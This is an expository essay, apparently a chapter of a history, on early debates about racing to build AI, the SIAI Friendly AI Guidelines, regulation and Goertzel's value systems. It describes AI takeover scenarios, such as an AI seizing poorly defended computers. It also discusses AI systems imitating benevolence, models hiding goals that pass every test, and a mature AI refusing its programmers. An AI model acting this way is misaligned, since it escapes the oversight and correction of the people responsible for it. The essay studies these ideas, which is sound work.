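During a controlled ascent, the AI holds back while its programmers catch up, which uses up some of the project's lead. A project that is six months ahead can spend three weeks on this and keep most of its lead, but if it spends eight months, the next project will overtake it, and that project may be careless. Yudkowsky therefore wanted any controlled ascent to take little time compared with the usual differences in speed between projects, and even less when the lead was short.

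However, the time a project needs depends on how much friendliness work it has left, not on its lead. In the best case, the programmers have already done everything they can think of and only need to talk with the AI about morality while it improves. A company that had added safeguards only one step before it needed them would have much more left to do. Yudkowsky thought that a fast controlled ascent might be impossible for such a company, and that people might have to accept the social risks of a long one. The company would also risk losing the race, so it has good reason to do the work early, when a delay would do less harm.

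A leading project also has to know how large its lead is, and its rivals can react if they hear that it has stopped. Yudkowsky wanted secrecy for a different reason, because he feared public panic. If a project found itself in a hard takeoff, he wanted it to call one adviser at the Institute, who would tell nobody else, including Yudkowsky.

Shulman and Armstrong thought even a small lead might matter a great deal, because once AI speeds up research, a rival only a few months behind could be many technological generations behind. The leader could then stop partway, use its early AI systems to enforce safety rules on everyone else, and "go slow" on the remaining steps. But it would have to rely on those systems before anyone had finished checking them, and they might only be imitating benevolence.

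### A model of the race

The careless projects Yudkowsky described mostly fail to see the danger. Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Institute, and Stuart Armstrong argued that people who see it might still cut corners, because a disaster would threaten everyone while the benefits of coming first would go to the winner. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which Shulman worked on as a research fellow at MIRI, turned this argument into a mathematical model.

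Each of n teams has a capability c, which is a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

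Dropping all precautions adds one point to a team's score, while capability can add at most μ. When μ is high, capability therefore counts for much more than recklessness. Yudkowsky made a similar claim about designed AI in 2001, when he wrote that differences in talent and funding would outweigh any time saved on friendliness.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own. The simplest case is the one where nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. Every team then chooses the same s and wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε:

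- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and that win is now riskier, so it loses ε/n.

These balance when

s = μ/(en)

and if μ is at least en, every team takes full precautions.

The number of projects matters here too. With e = 1 and μ = 10, ten teams take full precautions and there is no risk of disaster, but a hundred teams choose s = 0.1 and the risk is 90%. Each of the hundred teams has little chance of winning, so it has little to lose by making a win riskier. This happens even if every team knows about the danger.

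If each team knows its own capability x and nobody else's, the equilibrium is

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1)

up to a maximum of 1. The most capable team still wins, but weak teams take more risks than strong ones.

If every team knows every team's capability, the result depends on the gap Δ between the two best teams. To overtake, the runner-up has to cut its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore stays behind as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level, again up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1 and a gap of 0.2, the leader accepts an 80% risk of disaster to avoid losing.

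These formulas give the following risks of disaster when μ = 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer, while additional teams usually make it more dangerous. More teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. With enmity (e) at 0.5 and the importance of skill (μ) at 4, the risk is about 5% for two teams and 4% for five.

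Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. The race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They thought AI research in 2013 was close to that situation, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the model's parameters. With two teams and both e and μ at 0.5, the risk is 78% when each team knows only its own capability and 67% when each knows both.

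Every team in the model accepts that AI can cause a disaster and values a disaster at 0, yet the teams may still run a risk of 60% or more. So shared concern is not enough. The teams must also care less about who wins, and even then they may take risks. When they don't care at all who wins (e = 0), they all take full precautions if they know either no team's capability or every team's. But if each team knows only its own capability, the formula implies that a team with a capability below 1 still takes some risk. Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust, sharing technology, merging projects and agreeing on common aims, and wrote: "Friendly teams make friendly AIs." They also recommended steering research towards methods that offer little reward for taking risks. They noted that secrecy keeps teams ignorant of each other's progress but makes it harder for them to trust one another.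 UNU-MERIT, a research institute of the United Nations University, later published a discussion of a different remedy, in which governments make the race harder to enter so that fewer but more capable groups compete.

The model assumes that every team knows exactly how risky its own choices are, so it leaves out the kind of project that worried Yudkowsky in 2001. In reality people disagree about the risks, and Shulman and Armstrong expected those with the most optimistic estimates, or the most cavalier attitudes, to take the lead. A team that thinks it has chosen a safety level of 0.9 when the true level is 0.2 may win the race with no ill will towards anyone. Such a team needs to be convinced of the danger, because reducing enmity would not correct its mistake. The model also assumes that the winner takes everything and that nobody gets a second round to learn from a failure.

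### Could states agree to slow down?

A group of states could in principle agree to leave the equilibrium together. Some writers wanted regulation to slow AI down. Believers in a coming intelligence explosion replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat such regulation, and they sometimes pointed to the failure to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman (2009) took up this debate in *Arms control and intelligence explosions* and asked how far the nuclear comparison holds.

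His 2011 outline with Armstrong gives reasons on both sides. One is that states would gain more from an AI agreement than from a nuclear one. States can tolerate a new nuclear power because deterrence is fairly stable and existing powers protect their allies, but an AI capable of an intelligence explosion puts every state at risk as soon as someone develops it, through either an accident or its owner's military dominance.

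But an AI agreement would be much harder to enforce than a nuclear one. A bomb needs rare materials and large, recognisable equipment, while Shulman and Armstrong thought AI research needed only skilled people and computers. Inspectors would have to monitor both throughout each country. States can punish a nuclear violation afterwards, but a country that had secretly completed an intelligence explosion might be able to ignore any sanctions. AI also brings large benefits long before it becomes dangerous, so restricting it would be unpopular. Nuclear history gives little guidance about whether leaders would give up a decisive advantage to avoid a catastrophe. Some Manhattan Project scientists calculated whether a test might ignite the atmosphere, but they found this extremely improbable, so nobody had to make that choice.

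Later work mostly confirms that verification is the difficult part. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) adds that agreements are harder to maintain when many actors can get the technology and when one defection tempts others to follow. States then face the same problem as the hundred projects. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), inspectors would have to catch defectors quickly and reliably without exposing too many industrial or state secrets. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) casts doubt on whether this is possible for AI in general, because the more widely a country uses a technology, the more an inspection reveals about its security.

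The most ambitious proposal comes from the technical governance team at MIRI, the Institute's successor. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict both the scale of AI training and dangerous research. Very large training runs need enormous numbers of chips, so inspectors would have something physical to look for, which Shulman and Armstrong did not expect in 2011. It is still hard to see how anyone would check compliance with the research restrictions without watching the researchers.

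### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, doubted that there would be a single winner. He and Yudkowsky argued about this on a blog in late 2008, and the posts later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

Hanson asked his readers to imagine that they were investors. A company called UberTool has found a set of tools that can be used to improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself, repeat the cycle many times, and emerge when its costs are low enough to take over most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

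Hanson thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest to testing whether a small team could make itself far more productive by improving its own tools. In 1962 Engelbart saw that computers could help people make better computer tools, and he understood in some detail what those tools would look like. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the group dispersed. Hanson didn't think the team had failed for lack of a few insights, because tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AIs, or a single AI, should do any better.

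Hanson then listed conditions that affect how far one competitor pulls ahead of the others. The gap grows when winning once makes it easier to win again, or when success depends on a few crucial choices. It shrinks when firms buy from each other, share standards or learn each other's methods. One early form of life on Earth seems to have eliminated all its rivals, but the winners in farming and industry gained smaller leads, mainly, Hanson thought, because information had become much harder to keep secret. Anyone who feared one AI dominating the rest should therefore encourage the conditions that keep competitors close together.

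Yudkowsky objected that Hanson's first wording of this made "unfriendly" mean dominant. He argued that an AI could be more powerful than everyone else and still be friendly, if it didn't kill people or order them about. Hanson reworded the sentence, and Yudkowsky then accepted the whole list as an account of how much and how soon people need to worry about friendliness.

Yudkowsky and Hanson still disagreed about where AI falls on this spectrum. Yudkowsky added a factor he called recursivity, meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes a resource for producing more. He thought that this and the advantage of earlier wins explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't. A better text editor helps a programmer only a little and doesn't make the programmer cleverer, whereas a seed AI improves its own ability to make improvements. Yudkowsky also thought that AI projects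 with different values would share less than Engelbart had shared with fellow scientists, and that an AI which seized badly defended computers on the internet could hold them against other AIs. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity and didn't see why AIs would gain more from earlier wins than human teams with good tools.

Engelbart's project is weak evidence for Hanson's view, because people made all the improvements. Yudkowsky's evidence is also weak, since his main example of a mind pulling far ahead of its competitors is human evolution, which took a very long time. Several companies have since stayed fairly close to one another in AI, as Hanson would expect, but none of them yet has an AI that improves itself without people.

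Hanson's view weakens the case that every project must share the concern. If AI spreads through the economy as earlier technologies did, competitors and the law can keep one careless company from deciding everyone's future. This argument fails if a single bad AI could do damage that all the others together couldn't prevent or repair, which is what Yudkowsky meant by the ace of spades.

Hanson wanted ideas to leak so that no competitor could get far ahead, which helps if many AIs will share the world. But if the first AI will take over, leaks are dangerous, because in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a smaller gap between the best two teams leads the winner to take fewer precautions.

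### Are today's systems designed or evolved?

Yudkowsky's argument depends on whether computer search has replaced human design and whether making the AI friendly has become the programmers' main job, so that a project that skips this work finishes much sooner. He expected the two to go together.

Developers now largely produce AI models through search instead of design, and nobody writes the models' goals. Unlike directed evolution, though, training usually adjusts one system step by step instead of breeding from the best of many, and developers can stop to examine the system and train it further.

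It is less clear that skipping work on friendliness would save a company much time. Some of that work improves the product, because customers want a model that follows instructions and doesn't deceive them. Fixing a fault that people already understand can also take little work, as it did in experiments by Chen and colleagues on small models. In this respect, present systems look more like the designed case, where a project gains little by being careless.

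Friendliness in Yudkowsky's sense requires more than this, because it has to survive self-improvement. Nobody knows how much work that would take for a trained system, or how to check it. His estimate of a tenth came from a theory about goals that programmers write and can read. If checking a trained system takes years, a company that does only the easy part of the work will finish years before one that does all of it.

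## What were developers asked to do, and why by persuasion rather than law?

The Singularity Institute set out what it wanted from other developers in the voluntary SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI. Yudkowsky concluded that either regulating or banning AI would make unfriendly AI more likely. He preferred to run a friendly AI project and persuade other projects to do similar work.

### The recommendations

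In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky wrote that the Guidelines included features that projects might soon need for "forward compatibility". Presumably he meant that projects that built in these features early could add stronger safeguards later without starting over.

Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, quoted from recommendations 3, 4, 5 and 7, and a week later named the first recommendation in an email, a "Friendliness-topped goal system". In such a system, friendliness is the only thing the AI values for its own sake, and everything else it does, including improving itself, is a means to that end. A young AI can't work out why improving itself would help anyone, so it has to rely on its programmers' assurance that it would. According to Alex_Altair, in *Creating Friendly AI*, an online summary of the book, that assurance becomes irrelevant once the AI has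 enough evidence of its own.

Recommendation 3 concerned changes to the supergoal. The AI can accept them because it treats its programmers' statements as evidence, as in the blue sky example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI is undecided about whether it is wrong to read people's private letters, and expects its programmers to be right about such things 90% of the time. If one programmer says it is wrong, the AI becomes 90% confident. If a second programmer independently agrees, the odds rise from 9:1 to 81:1, or about 99%. If the AI then learns that the first programmer meant to type something else, it drops that evidence and returns to 90%. An AI that took the rule as correct by definition would resist the correction, as the car-painting AI did.

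The second programmer's opinion is worth much less if he was only repeating the first, so the AI has to know where its beliefs come from. Recommendation 5, called "causal validity semantics", applied the same idea to the AI's own design. The AI would model the events that led to its creation and judge which of them were good reasons for it to be the way it is. A programmer's careful judgement might be a good reason, but a typing error or an unconscious prejudice would not. Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to find and remove such a prejudice even in its own source code.

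In the book's list of common questions, Yudkowsky asked who he was to decide what friendliness is, and answered that he was nobody. A mature friendly AI would refuse any request from its programmers that it would refuse from anyone else. He wanted a mind with at least the moral understanding of Martin Luther King. Following the Guidelines is therefore a lot to ask of a company that hopes to sell its AI, because the company would eventually have to give up control of it.

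Yudkowsky also wanted every self-improving program to have the improvements counter, even if its makers didn't expect it to become intelligent. He thought installing one would show that a project had begun to take friendliness seriously. The counter alone would not hold a more mature AI, so the AI itself had to want to pause. It would believe that too much growth without human guidance could make it unfriendly. After 50,000 improvements that no programmer had checked, the value it placed on further growth would fall from, say, +1,000 to −100, and it would stop improving itself and call the programmers. At 51,000, the value would fall to −10,000, and the AI would go into stasis until they arrived. In case this failed in a fairly young AI, an ordinary program would shut it down at 51,050.

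A project did not need all these features from the start. As Alex_Altair summarises the book, an AI must treat its goals as hypotheses once it can resist changes to them. It must be able to judge its own origins once it can imagine finding a flaw in its moral philosophy, and the whole system must be ready before a hard takeoff is remotely possible. At a minimum, Yudkowsky asked developers to include a friendliness supergoal, goals treated as hypotheses, and the counter. He thought these would give an AI a "nonzero chance" of handling a hard takeoff safely, even one that began the next day, though nobody had a seed AI to test this on.

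### Regulation

Yudkowsky did not want Congress to turn his book into law. He thought AI was safer mainly because the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were most likely to solve the problem. He expected a committee to enforce whatever sounded most plausible to its members. Nearly every proposal he had heard was for some "unbreakable" or "nontamperable" restraint, in the spirit of Asimov's laws. People who thought this way would see an AI that could revise its goals and rewrite its own code as full of loopholes, and would probably ban the features he believed would make it safe.

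He conceded that a review board might do some good even if it understood friendliness no better than the average researcher, as long as at least one leading project understood it even less. The question was how much damage the board would do by forcing its ideas on all the other projects.

This concession matters more as the number of projects grows. If each project has a 5% chance of being less competent than the board, the chance of at least one such project is 40% with ten projects and over 99% with a hundred. Yudkowsky's case against a review board is therefore weakest in a race between a hundred projects with a great surplus of computing power, which he thought was the most dangerous situation. A board could also interfere with more good projects in such a race, but those projects were going to lose anyway.

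He also thought that nobody could verify whether a project had complied, and he compared friendly AI with molecular nanotechnology. The Foresight Institute had developed guidelines for that field during and after a workshop on research policy. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the institute's members discussed regulation throughout the 1990s and settled on a formal text in 1999 and 2000. Their main fear was that a tiny machine able to copy itself might escape. One guideline was that any such machine carrying a full description of its own manufacture should encrypt it, so that a single copying error would make the description unreadable. An inspector could test this by changing one character and checking whether the description could still be read.

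Yudkowsky thought an inspector could also check, with more difficulty, whether an AI treated its goals as hypotheses. But the Guidelines depended on "unity of will", meaning that the AI and its programmers were not working against each other, and an inspector could not confirm that by examining any single component. Nor could an inspector tell whether the programmers had deceived themselves when they explained to the AI why something was right. He compared a friendliness law to a law requiring modular code, which is code divided into parts that a programmer can change separately. A programmer who didn't understand the idea could still write code that looked modular. He did not believe anyone could write a law that a court could check and that would guarantee a friendly AI.

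The nanotechnology guidelines were easier to verify only in theory, because nobody had built a self-replicating machine of this kind. A guarantee is also a very high standard. Building codes do not guarantee that a bridge will stand, but they rule out some common causes of collapse. A rule requiring Yudkowsky's improvement counter could have worked the same way. He called the counter a fairly ordinary programming problem and estimated that even a simple version would provide 90% of the possible benefit for 10% of the effort. An inspector could feed it fake improvements and see whether it stopped the program.

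Yudkowsky much preferred informal pressure to law. He wanted people who understood friendliness to judge how well a project was doing. A list of features, test problems and performance measures could inform their judgement but not replace it. He expected to improve his own theory, and feared that researchers would stop debating freely once one theory had political power behind it. The Foresight Institute's October 2004 draft took a step in this direction for nanotechnology by letting organisations score their own compliance. But informal pressure only works if outsiders can see what a project is doing, so a company that works in secret can escape it more easily than it can escape an inspector with a warrant.

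### Relinquishment

Bill Joy, co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* magazine in April 2000 that people should give up developing the most dangerous technologies, including advanced AI, which he called relinquishment. Yudkowsky objected to Joy's repeated use of "we", arguing that humanity was not united enough to carry out such a decision. If it were, he wrote, it could end world hunger much more easily.

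Even if most countries banned AI, growing computing power would bring it within reach of the countries that had refused to join, then smaller groups, and then lone hackers. Stopping the growth of computing power would require the whole world to give up a technology it used every day. Yudkowsky would not believe this could happen until the world had given up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses.

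He thought a ban made more sense for technologies that do harm only when they are common. A backlash against human cloning might keep it rare and expensive, even if a few laboratories carried on. With AI, a single project could do harm. A ban that failed would drive projects out of public view, stop academics from sharing work on friendliness, and leave the field to people less likely to care about it. He thought even a campaign that changed no laws could do harm, because the public would fear all AI without distinguishing careful projects from careless ones.

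Yudkowsky used invented numbers to show how wanting to escape all risk can lead people to choose a greater risk. In his example, one policy has a 5% chance of avoiding a threat to humanity's survival altogether and a 95% chance of leaving a 90% risk of disaster. Another policy carries a definite 20% risk. The first policy's overall risk is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, but it may still appeal to people who find any such risk unacceptable.

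If the first policy is a ban, it needs about a 78% chance of success to be the better choice, assuming that building AI carefully carries a 20% risk. If that risk were 70%, a ban would need only about a 22% chance. So people can agree that a ban will probably fail and still disagree about whether to attempt it. This may help explain why MIRI's researchers proposed restricting AI training in 2025. A ban is also less hopeless than Yudkowsky expected, because a lone hacker in a basement can't yet train the most capable models.

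### Selective support

Yudkowsky thought the best way to influence technology was nearly always to choose the kind you like and speed it up. He called this selective support. For the Institute, this meant starting its own friendly AI project, spreading the theory in *Creating Friendly AI* as widely as possible, and persuading other projects to adopt it.

The Institute also wanted friendly AI to arrive before other powerful technologies. Yudkowsky argued that an AI, unlike a tool, can have a conscience and refuse to do harm. If AIs were roughly as capable as people and had jobs, one at an advertising company might refuse to target cigarette adverts at people, and one in nanotechnology might work enthusiastically on defences but refuse to develop weapons. Friendly AI would help people deal with nanotechnology more than safe nanotechnology would help them deal with AI.

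A law does no good until its supporters have enough political power to pass it, whereas selective support can help from the first convert onwards, which is an advantage for a very small organisation. However, persuading ninety-nine projects out of a hundred may still not be enough. Selective support works much better when a few projects are far ahead and the Institute can reach all of them.

### Hibbard's case for politics

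On 9 May 2003, Hibbard sent the mailing lists a four-point critique, arguing first that the Institute had ignored politics. He expected the most dangerous AIs to run on computers costing $5 billion, because only rich organisations could afford machines that formed close personal relationships with huge numbers of people. He thought those organisations, rather than their researchers, would choose what the AIs valued. Corporations would choose profit, and governments political and military power. Researchers with better intentions would sell their ideas, publish them, or have them seized by the state. Hibbard argued that only a strong public movement could force such organisations to protect everyone's interests, and that it would need an agency to monitor AI development and enforce the rules.

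Yudkowsky replied the next day that few people want to destroy the world, and that the danger was somebody doing it by accident. He argued that if developers don't know how to give an AI values reliably, a company that tries to make one pursue profit will leave itself and everybody else with something it did not intend. In that case, people who fight over an AI's values are only fighting over "who gets to commit suicide". If developers do know how, they can also give it values that fairly represent humanity. He found it hard to believe that anyone who understood the problem that deeply would use the knowledge for something so "small and mean".

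The last step is weak, because knowing how to be fair does not make a person or a company want to be. Yudkowsky's argument also leaves out partial control. Companies can now train a model to follow their policies most of the time, though not reliably enough to trust it with much greater power. This degree of control is enough for an owner to profit at other people's expense, long before anyone can make a superintelligent AI friendly. Hibbard was also right about the size of the organisations, since companies now spend $5 billion or more on a single data centre.

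Yudkowsky thought Hibbard was worrying about a different kind of AI. He wrote that Hibbard's politics assumed that AIs were merely powerful tools, that everyone would improve them at about the same rate, and that a government official could read an AI's morality from its design. If those assumptions held, Yudkowsky was willing to call the problem ordinary politics, but he was worried about an AI that improved itself in a hard takeoff.

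Hibbard denied most of this the following day, saying he had never claimed that safe AI would be easy to build or simple to regulate. He pointed out that government workers already inspected the designs of nuclear power stations, and that Americans had stopped building new stations because they doubted their safety. But nuclear inspectors know the signs that a reactor is about to fail, and nobody yet knew what signs to look for in an AI's goals. Two weeks later, Hibbard explained that he expected years or decades between the first intelligent machines and a rapid rise in intelligence, so the public would notice and politicians would respond in time. He agreed that regulation would be pointless if the rise came before they could.

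Second, he argued that the Guidelines relied on undefined words. Recommendation 4 used "valid" and "good", recommendation 5 referred to the programmers' intentions, and recommendation 7 used "mistaken". A rich organisation could define these words to suit itself and still claim to have followed the Guidelines.

Yudkowsky admitted that his theory was incomplete, but he thought people who raised this objection misunderstood the purpose of the Guidelines. He had not written them to force programmers to do anything. He would be astonished if he could teach the method even to fully cooperative people who gave it a great deal of time, and he saw little or no hope for people who were only "casually agreeable". No guidelines he could write would make a project safe unless its researchers understood the problem well enough to have written them themselves.

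This admission weakens the Guidelines more than anything in Hibbard's critique does. A list that helps only the people who could have written it does not make anyone else's project safe. At best, it draws attention to the problem and gets a few able people to study it. The admission also means that persuasion would be much slower than Yudkowsky's plan suggested, because the Institute had to train developers as well as win their agreement.

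Durant Schoon, another member of the SL4 list, defended the Guidelines on different grounds. He argued that an AI with only a fixed set of values can lose them if somebody tampers with it or its circumstances change, while an AI that understands why people hold those values can work them out again. Hibbard answered that values can only come from other values, so an AI asked to keep the good ones needs some standard of what is good, and he said the Guidelines did not provide one. Logically, Hibbard was right, and someone has to supply the starting standard. Schoon's AI could still repair many mistakes in the values built on that standard, but a mistake in the standard itself might go uncorrected.

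Hibbard made this problem his third point. In *Creating Friendly AI*, the AI arrives at its final idea of friendliness by studying people and distinguishing what all humans share, what varies between them, and what belongs to one personality. Hibbard objected that this takes a superintelligent AI, and that the book did not specify the values that should guide the AI before it reached that level. Yudkowsky replied that a young AI should not be acting in the real world. If it had to, it should do what its programmer told it, perhaps with some right to refuse. Hibbard pointed out that the AI would need access to large numbers of people to study them. Yudkowsky accepted that the theory would not be finished until it specified how to teach the AI.

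In his fourth point, Hibbard argued that the Institute relied too heavily on Bayesian reasoning, the method of updating beliefs in proportion to the evidence, and that learning from rewards was more fundamental to intelligence. Yudkowsky thought instead that learning from rewards followed from Bayesian reasoning. Hibbard then said his main worry was that the Guidelines treated some parts of intelligence as parts of friendliness. He argued that any intelligent machine would model the events that led to its creation, so recommendation 5 did not need to include this. But an AI may understand that its goal came from a typing error and still pursue it. Recommendation 5 was for an AI that would treat the error as a reason to change, which intelligence alone does not provide. The two men later had much the same disagreement over smiley faces.

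### A draft law

On 26 May 2003, Yudkowsky repeated a challenge that he said had defeated every supporter of regulation so far. He asked Hibbard to name one specific regulation, in enough detail to enforce, that would make a safe outcome more likely if the government tried to enforce it. Hibbard said he had no practical experience of regulation, but he answered within three days:

- The rule would apply to any machine that learned and could perform at least N operations a second, with N at perhaps 10¹⁵.
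- Such a machine could have only one initial value, human happiness, as in Hibbard's 2001 proposal. Experts on human behaviour would train the algorithm that recognised it.
- Harmless learning programs that needed more computing power could apply for exemptions.

Hibbard described two ways to enforce this. The stricter one would allow only a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build such machines. The other would let private projects apply for licences, with inspectors working inside their design teams. The designers would have to convince the inspectors that they were complying. In both cases, the National Academies of Engineering and Science would oversee reviews of every design. Few companies can make chips, so the government could require powerful ones to stop working in large clusters without an inspection certificate. Police could find illegal projects through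 informers, because such ambitious projects would be hard to run without many people knowing. Treaties and an international inspectorate, like the one for nuclear energy, would cover other countries.

The first half of this draft supports Yudkowsky's fears about regulation because it would have written one theory of friendliness into law. Both men later gave up their 2001 designs, so a law based on either one would have forced every project to build a design that its own inventor later considered wrong.

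Hibbard's threshold of 10¹⁵ operations a second is also out of date. He chose it to lie between ordinary computing and an intelligence well above the human level, but one high-end AI chip now exceeds it. He thought that chips performing 10¹² operations a second, about a tenth of what a PlayStation 5 performs, would be plenty for home use, and suggested banning open sales of anything faster if enforcement had to be strict.

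Hibbard's plan for enforcement has held up better, because large AI projects still depend on a few chip factories and on buildings that are hard to hide. He also answered the worry that a law would slow down only the honest projects. He argued that illegal projects would be even slower because they would have to hide their computers and staff, while honest ones could receive government funding. He conceded that countries that refused to regulate were "a disturbing problem".

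Neither of them suggested the counter, which may be the best answer to Yudkowsky's challenge. A law requiring a counter in every self-improving program would be specific and enforceable, and by his own estimate it would do some good. It would not control a mature AI, but Yudkowsky only asked for a regulation that improved the odds.

Hibbard returned to the subject in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), after the Institute had replaced the Guidelines' account of friendliness. He welcomed the removal of the undefined words but thought the Institute was still ignoring politics. He took the new theory to mean that people should not fight over who designed an AI, because designers with good and bad intentions were equally likely to get it wrong. That left the Institute hoping to build AI before Google, IBM, Microsoft, the Pentagon and the Japanese government did.

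Hibbard didn't think the government would let the Institute keep its work even if it succeeded. In 1977, George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device, and the government ordered him to keep it secret. But as Hibbard noted, so many people went on to publish work on cryptography that the government more or less gave up trying to stop them. His other objection is harder to answer. The Institute's AI might find that humanity's wishes agreed too little to act on and decide not to create a superintelligent mind, but that would not stop anyone else from creating one.

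### The laws that followed

As of late 2026, laws regulate the most capable AI models but mostly do not prescribe their design. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total. A machine at Hibbard's limit of 10¹⁵ operations a second would need more than 300 years to perform that many. The Act requires the company behind a systemic-risk model to test it, assess and reduce serious risks, secure it against theft, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines, and it can evaluate a model itself or require a company to withdraw it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents.

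Neither law tells a developer what goals to give an AI or how to build them in, so neither contains the "nonoverridable Asimov Laws" that Yudkowsky predicted. China's 2023 rules on generative AI come closer. They require services to uphold "core socialist values", but they govern a model's output more than how it works. They also show that a government can use regulation to put its own values into AI, which is why Hibbard insisted on democratic control.

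Yudkowsky's point about verification still applies. An inspector can find out whether a company ran its tests and reported its incidents, but a model may pass every test and still have goals that nobody has found. The European and Californian laws work within this limit by regulating what the company does. They may catch a careless developer, as Yudkowsky conceded a review board could, without forcing one theory of friendliness on all the other developers.

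Europe set up the kind of agency Hibbard wanted, with real powers, after machines had begun to surprise people, as he had expected. But there is still no law deciding what AIs should value, the central part of his proposal, so companies make most of those choices. Hibbard had also assumed that rich organisations would accept regulation only under pressure from a public movement, but in September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety rules in the United States. A company may want such rules for its own reasons, such as preferring one national law to many state laws.

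## How did the builders of general AI answer?

The builders of general AI mostly agreed that it could be dangerous and that they had to give it good values, but they refused to wait until somebody had worked out how. Ben Goertzel argued with the Institute about this for longer than any other builder. He thought people would learn how to make an AI good by building and studying early ones.

Yudkowsky visited Goertzel's company, Webmind, in New York in 2000. Twenty-five years later, Goertzel recalled in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* that Yudkowsky had come to persuade the company to stop, or at least to think very hard about safety. Yudkowsky also showed him Flare, a programming language he was developing to create a general AI himself, which Goertzel saw as a contradiction. Yudkowsky's position was consistent with the Institute's plan, but a builder could easily take his warning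 as advice from a competitor.

### Abstract values at the top

After two years of debate on the SL4 list and in person, Goertzel (2002) set out his own approach in the essay *Thoughts on AI Morality*. He wanted to know which values were likely to last in an AI that keeps rewriting itself, and how its makers could give it the ones they preferred. He thought the makers should put very abstract values at the top, program those in directly where possible, and teach the AI more specific values through experience.

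Goertzel argued that nearly everybody values human life, but people derive very different rules from it. Most Americans accepted capital punishment, for example, while people in many other countries found it barbaric. An AI that worked on different principles from a human brain would differ from people even more than people differ from each other, so he thought it foolish to expect one to arrive at modern Western morality by itself. If its basic value was life in general, it might regard a rule about valuing humans much as people regard a rule about valuing cows.

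Goertzel expected any complex mind to settle into what he called a "dual network", in which abstract concepts sit above concrete ones and control them. Yudkowsky's design instead put friendliness to humans, a fairly concrete value, at the top and made everything else serve it. Goertzel thought that a self-modifying AI would soon rearrange such a structure, and that friendliness might not survive the change. He thought values that fit the dual network were more likely to last, even if they were less ideal to begin with.

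Ben Goertzel sorted the values he wanted an AI to have into "Easy" and "Hard" ones. An AI can measure the Easy ones mathematically, such as creating new patterns, knowing a diverse set of patterns and staying healthy. The Hard ones involve life and happiness, which a newborn AI has no concept of. His system, Novamente, had a component called the PleasureNode, loosely equivalent to the signals that carry pleasure in a brain. Its programmers had wired it to respond to several of the Easy values. For the Hard values, human teachers would raise the AI's pleasure directly whenever it was among living things or happy people, until it learned to value them.

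Goertzel's AI system, Novamente, could not yet recognise a happy person, and he had put off work on its senses for at least a couple of years. He warned that an AI without senses could become superhuman without ever learning to tell whether a human was happy.

One of the Easy values, an AI's concern for its own health, came from experiment. Goertzel's team gave early prototypes the goal of keeping themselves healthy because the prototypes had to immediately treat using up all their memory as bad. In theory, an AI shouldn't need this goal built in, because it can work out that a broken AI does nobody any good.

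The teachers' reward has the flaw that Yudkowsky later pointed out in Hibbard's smiles, since an AI may come to value the reward and not the people. The problem with the hierarchy is that values can last without being good for anyone. An AI that cares most about new patterns may keep that value forever and still decide to turn the matter people are made of into something more interesting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that abstract values have an 80% chance of lasting but only a 20% chance of being good for humans if they do, while friendliness has a 30% chance of lasting and a 90% chance of being good if it does. Yudkowsky's design then succeeds 27% of the time and Goertzel's 16%. Goertzel called compassion the key to getting AIs to treat humans well, but compassion depends on the Hard values, which he considered less likely to last.

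### Would a goal stay the same?

Yudkowsky had asked Goertzel to write about Novamente's goals. In the email *Novamente goal system* (March 2002), Goertzel sent SL4 the first draft of a section on friendly AI from a book about the system. The design included a goal named MaximizeFriendliness. Programmers could make it dominate the other goals by constantly feeding it activation and encouraging the system to treat them as parts of it. Goertzel could therefore build something close to Yudkowsky's hierarchy, but he doubted it would last.

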